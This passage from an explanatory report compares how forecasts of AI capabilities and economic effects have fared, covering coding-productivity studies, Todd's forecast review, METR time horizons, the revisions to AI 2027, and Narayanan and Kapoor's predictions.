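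Demirer and colleagues found that commits rose by 36% and releases by 10% with autocomplete, and by 180% and 30% once agents were added. Releases therefore grew less relative to commits with agents than with autocomplete alone. This suggests that agents had not yet begun to clear the bottlenecks between commit and release, even though some could prepare a whole pull request alone. If AI starts taking over the rest of the process, growth in releases should begin to catch up with growth in commits.

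Researchers also disagree about whether the gains come from better models or more practice. He and colleagues found that output grew with accumulated use, and that AI users gained no more than non-users after any of three major model releases. This favours the view that gains come gradually, as people learn to use a tool. But few developers at the company still worked without AI by then, so the estimates are imprecise, and a new model could also have helped non-users through automatic code review. In Demirer and colleagues' much larger sample, the effects did follow major model launches.

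None of these studies covers the most capable recent agents. The records used by He and colleagues end in April 2026 and those used by Chen and Stratton end in March, but the public models with time horizons of up to 27 hours were measured in November. Any effect of those models on finished software will take months to appear in such records, and longer to appear in national statistics.

Even more recent data would not be enough to forecast the effects of general AI, because the relationship between ability and output may not be linear. In the bottleneck model, an economist who observed AI doing only one of the two kinds of task would correctly measure small returns, but might wrongly expect returns to stay small after AI learned to do the other. So although the small gains in releases are good evidence about AI that writes code for people to review, they are weak evidence about AI that could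 review code as well as people can.

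## How past forecasts have fared

Most of the economic data fit both views, so either side can explain them afterwards. Weak productivity figures, for example, can be explained by the time firms need to reorganise, as people who expected slow change would argue, or by the best models being too new to affect the figures, as people who expected fast change would argue. A forecast for a specific date is a harder test because the forecaster has to commit to an answer before seeing the data.

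Forecasters often grade probabilities with the Brier score, (p − x)², where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Benjamin Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics by December 2027. AI solved one in September 2026, so he scored 0.93², or 0.86. Anyone who had said 50% gave the actual outcome about seven times as much probability, which is a reason to raise the odds on that person's view of AI, relative to Todd's, about sevenfold.

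Forecasts of AI's capabilities and of its economic or social effects need separate scores, because a forecaster can be good at only one of them. In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", which anticipated chatbots, written reasoning and agents. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say that its predictions about social effects got even the direction of change wrong, as Kokotajlo has conceded. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reaches a similar conclusion and warns that a good record on capabilities is becoming less useful as politics and the economy increasingly affect how AI turns out.

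### Todd's review of 18 months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. Many of the forecasts came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of the superforecasters earned that name by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a US intelligence agency's tournament.

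| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
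| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. Experts underestimated it less, and only company leaders were mostly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what the leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months. He had expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% in 2030, but they did so more than three years earlier.

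He blames his misses on two mistakes. First, nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster progress of 2024 would continue or return to the older trend, and he often forecast a rate between the two. Second, he misread low scores. Test scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, on which a rise from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds of success, as does a rise from 10% to 20%, so a model that has gained two points may be about to gain ten.

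The revenue forecasts are partly about economic effect, but revenue measures what customers pay rather than what they gain. A hundred billion dollars is also only about a third of 1% of US GDP. Forecasters have done well so far on the wider economy. Todd and most of the others expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and none has appeared.

### How the choice of forecasts affects the verdict

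Todd chose the forecasts himself, and he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. A finding that even he was too cautious suits that argument, though he reports his misses in detail. The misses also aren't independent. If the same acceleration raised scores in mathematics and programming and lengthened time horizons, three bad forecasts provide little more evidence than one.

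Forecasting questions also favour abilities that are easy to test. In a Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that forecasters define milestones narrowly because they need unambiguous outcomes. For example, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about "human-machine intelligence parity" depends on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. LLMs have improved fastest in subjects like these, so a record built on such questions probably overstates how far forecasters have underestimated AI in general.

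Another group of forecasters did much better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median respondent to one survey expected a FrontierMath score of 40% at the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. The forecasts were too low for simple computer tasks (60% against 72.6%) and for Cybench, a hacking test (62% against 82%). They were too high for SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing software bugs (88% against 81% for the best model). So "almost everyone" is too strong, at least for capabilities. The same respondents underestimated AI companies' revenue by a factor of about two.

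Some sceptics' business forecasts have failed badly. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu checked a November 2024 talk in which Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue grew by 22% in 2025, and in the first half of 2026 it was 30% higher than a year earlier. This is evidence against Zitron's judgement of companies, but it is hardly evidence about what LLMs can do, since Meta makes most of its money from advertising.

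Anthropic made the boldest company forecast, predicting "powerful AI" by early 2027, and that date is now close. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but criticises the forecast as imprecise and lacking intermediate milestones, and considers it unlikely to come true.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

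Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In this scenario, AI takes over coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. They presented it as the single most likely course of events, though their median dates were later. The scenario is unusually easy to score because it gives numbers for specific dates.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated that reality was moving at about 65% of the pace in the project's AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, events placed 21 to 32 months after the scenario's publication would happen after 32 to 49 months, so the 2027 takeover would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The project graded its own work, and averaging individual predictions instead of categories would have raised the figure to 75%. It preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions were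 about computing power.

By August they put the pace at 70% to 90%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) acknowledges that their forecasts had been less accurate on politics than on technology. The scenario had China's government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which apparently had not happened, and a survey showed no change in how much the public cared about AI.

The average pace combines predictions that differed widely in accuracy. The scenario had the leading company earning $55 billion a year by the end of 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic at around $65 billion in September. But a central version of its authors' 2025 model also implied an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. METR's 27-hour horizon at 50% success suggests a horizon of only 2.7 to 5.4 hours at 80%. That is 22 to 44 times shorter than the model implied, or 16 to 20 months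 behind if horizons double every 3.6 months.

The authors' own forecasts have moved in both directions:

- In December 2025 their new model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had, as AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports.
- In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR's horizons were growing faster than he had assumed (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*).
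- In November 2026 all the authors forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

The November change came mainly from METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from the report that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would be five months ahead of the scenario. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the change on a logarithmic scale, AI's contribution is 2^0.8, or 1.74. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model.

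A surprise of that size is a reason to doubt both the model and the measurement. If the overall pace is 1.3 times the old one, the low end of METR's range, the same calculation gives AI a contribution of only 1.23. The revised dates also depend on the method. One version of the model gives a median of February 2027, while extrapolating from Anthropic staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that many others have reconsidered their forecasts, and that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Since they were reacting to the same report, their agreement adds little independent evidence.

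### Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions

Narayanan and Kapoor made fewer predictions with dates, and several can't be scored yet. The rows below on benchmarks and routine tasks come from *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and others, 2025), a statement they wrote with people who wrote *AI 2027*.

| Prediction | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events | Holding, but only just |
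| AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interest | Too loose without an agreed measure of self-interest |
| AI will keep spreading slowly where mistakes are costly | Too loose, with no date or rate |
| A growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI | Too loose, with no date or amount |
| Transformative economic effects will take decades | Too distant |
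| Existing benchmarks will probably saturate by 2028 | Ahead of schedule on many tests |
| AI will keep failing at some routine tasks through at least 2029 | Holding, with three years to go |
| Automating every task in most cognitive jobs won't cause a sudden break | Not testable until AI can do this |

The forecasting prediction is the most informative because it follows from a clear mechanism. Chance limits how accurate forecasts can be, and skilled people have already nearly reached that limit. An AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time in September, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). But *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in a separate comparison over the summer, ten professionals scored 0.26 points per question higher than a team of the ten best bots, which is a statistical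 tie. The professionals had led by 20 points a year earlier.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* lists the predictions about forecasting and persuasion among those that events have falsified or soon will. That is premature for forecasting, because matching the professionals is not the same as outperforming them. If the limit is real, AI should now stop improving relative to the professionals. The bots' gain between spring and summer was too small to distinguish from chance. This is consistent with a limit, but two seasons are not enough to establish one.

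Narayanan added the last prediction in the table in a 2026 note. He expects AI to do any task people can specify, leaving them the hard-to-formalise work between tasks. He cites software as a precedent, because AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies and they still need engineers. The example supports his prediction, but it covers one field over about a year, and AI could later learn the work between tasks.

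### The slowdown that hasn't come

An early-2026 forecast predicted that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027. This looks wrong for 2026, since METR's November figures show no clear slowdown, but growth could still slow in 2027.

From 27 hours, the time horizon would grow to about 270 hours by November 2027 at the current doubling time of 3.6 months, but to only about 90 if the doubling time returned to seven months. These figures are far enough apart to distinguish despite the uncertainty in METR's estimates, provided METR can build tasks that long. A slowdown would count against the dates in *AI 2027*, but it wouldn't confirm that AI is a normal technology, since Narayanan and Kapoor's argument allows capabilities to advance at any speed.

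### Outcomes on which the two views disagree

The table compares Narayanan and Kapoor's expectations with those in *AI 2027*, whose timetable for general AI is among the fastest. The first two entries in the right-hand column reflect published forecasts, and the others follow from the expectation that AI will soon match top experts at nearly everything. These entries all assume that companies and governments don't deliberately slow development. If they do slow it, missed dates would show little about what the technology could have done.

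| Outcome | AI as a normal technology | A fast route to general AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI research at a leading company by the end of 2027 | People still choose the direction and judge the results | The company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI |
| White-collar work by the end of 2027 | AI still fails at some routine tasks | A 35% to 65% chance that AI can do all of it |
| Jobs in software by 2029 | Engineers keep the work between automated tasks, and jobs change gradually | AI can do that work too, and demand for engineers falls sharply |
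| Geopolitical forecasting by 2029 | The best AI remains roughly level with teams of trained people | AI is clearly ahead |
| US economic growth by 2030 | Close to the usual 2% a year | Well above 2%, unless physical work or slow adoption holds it back |
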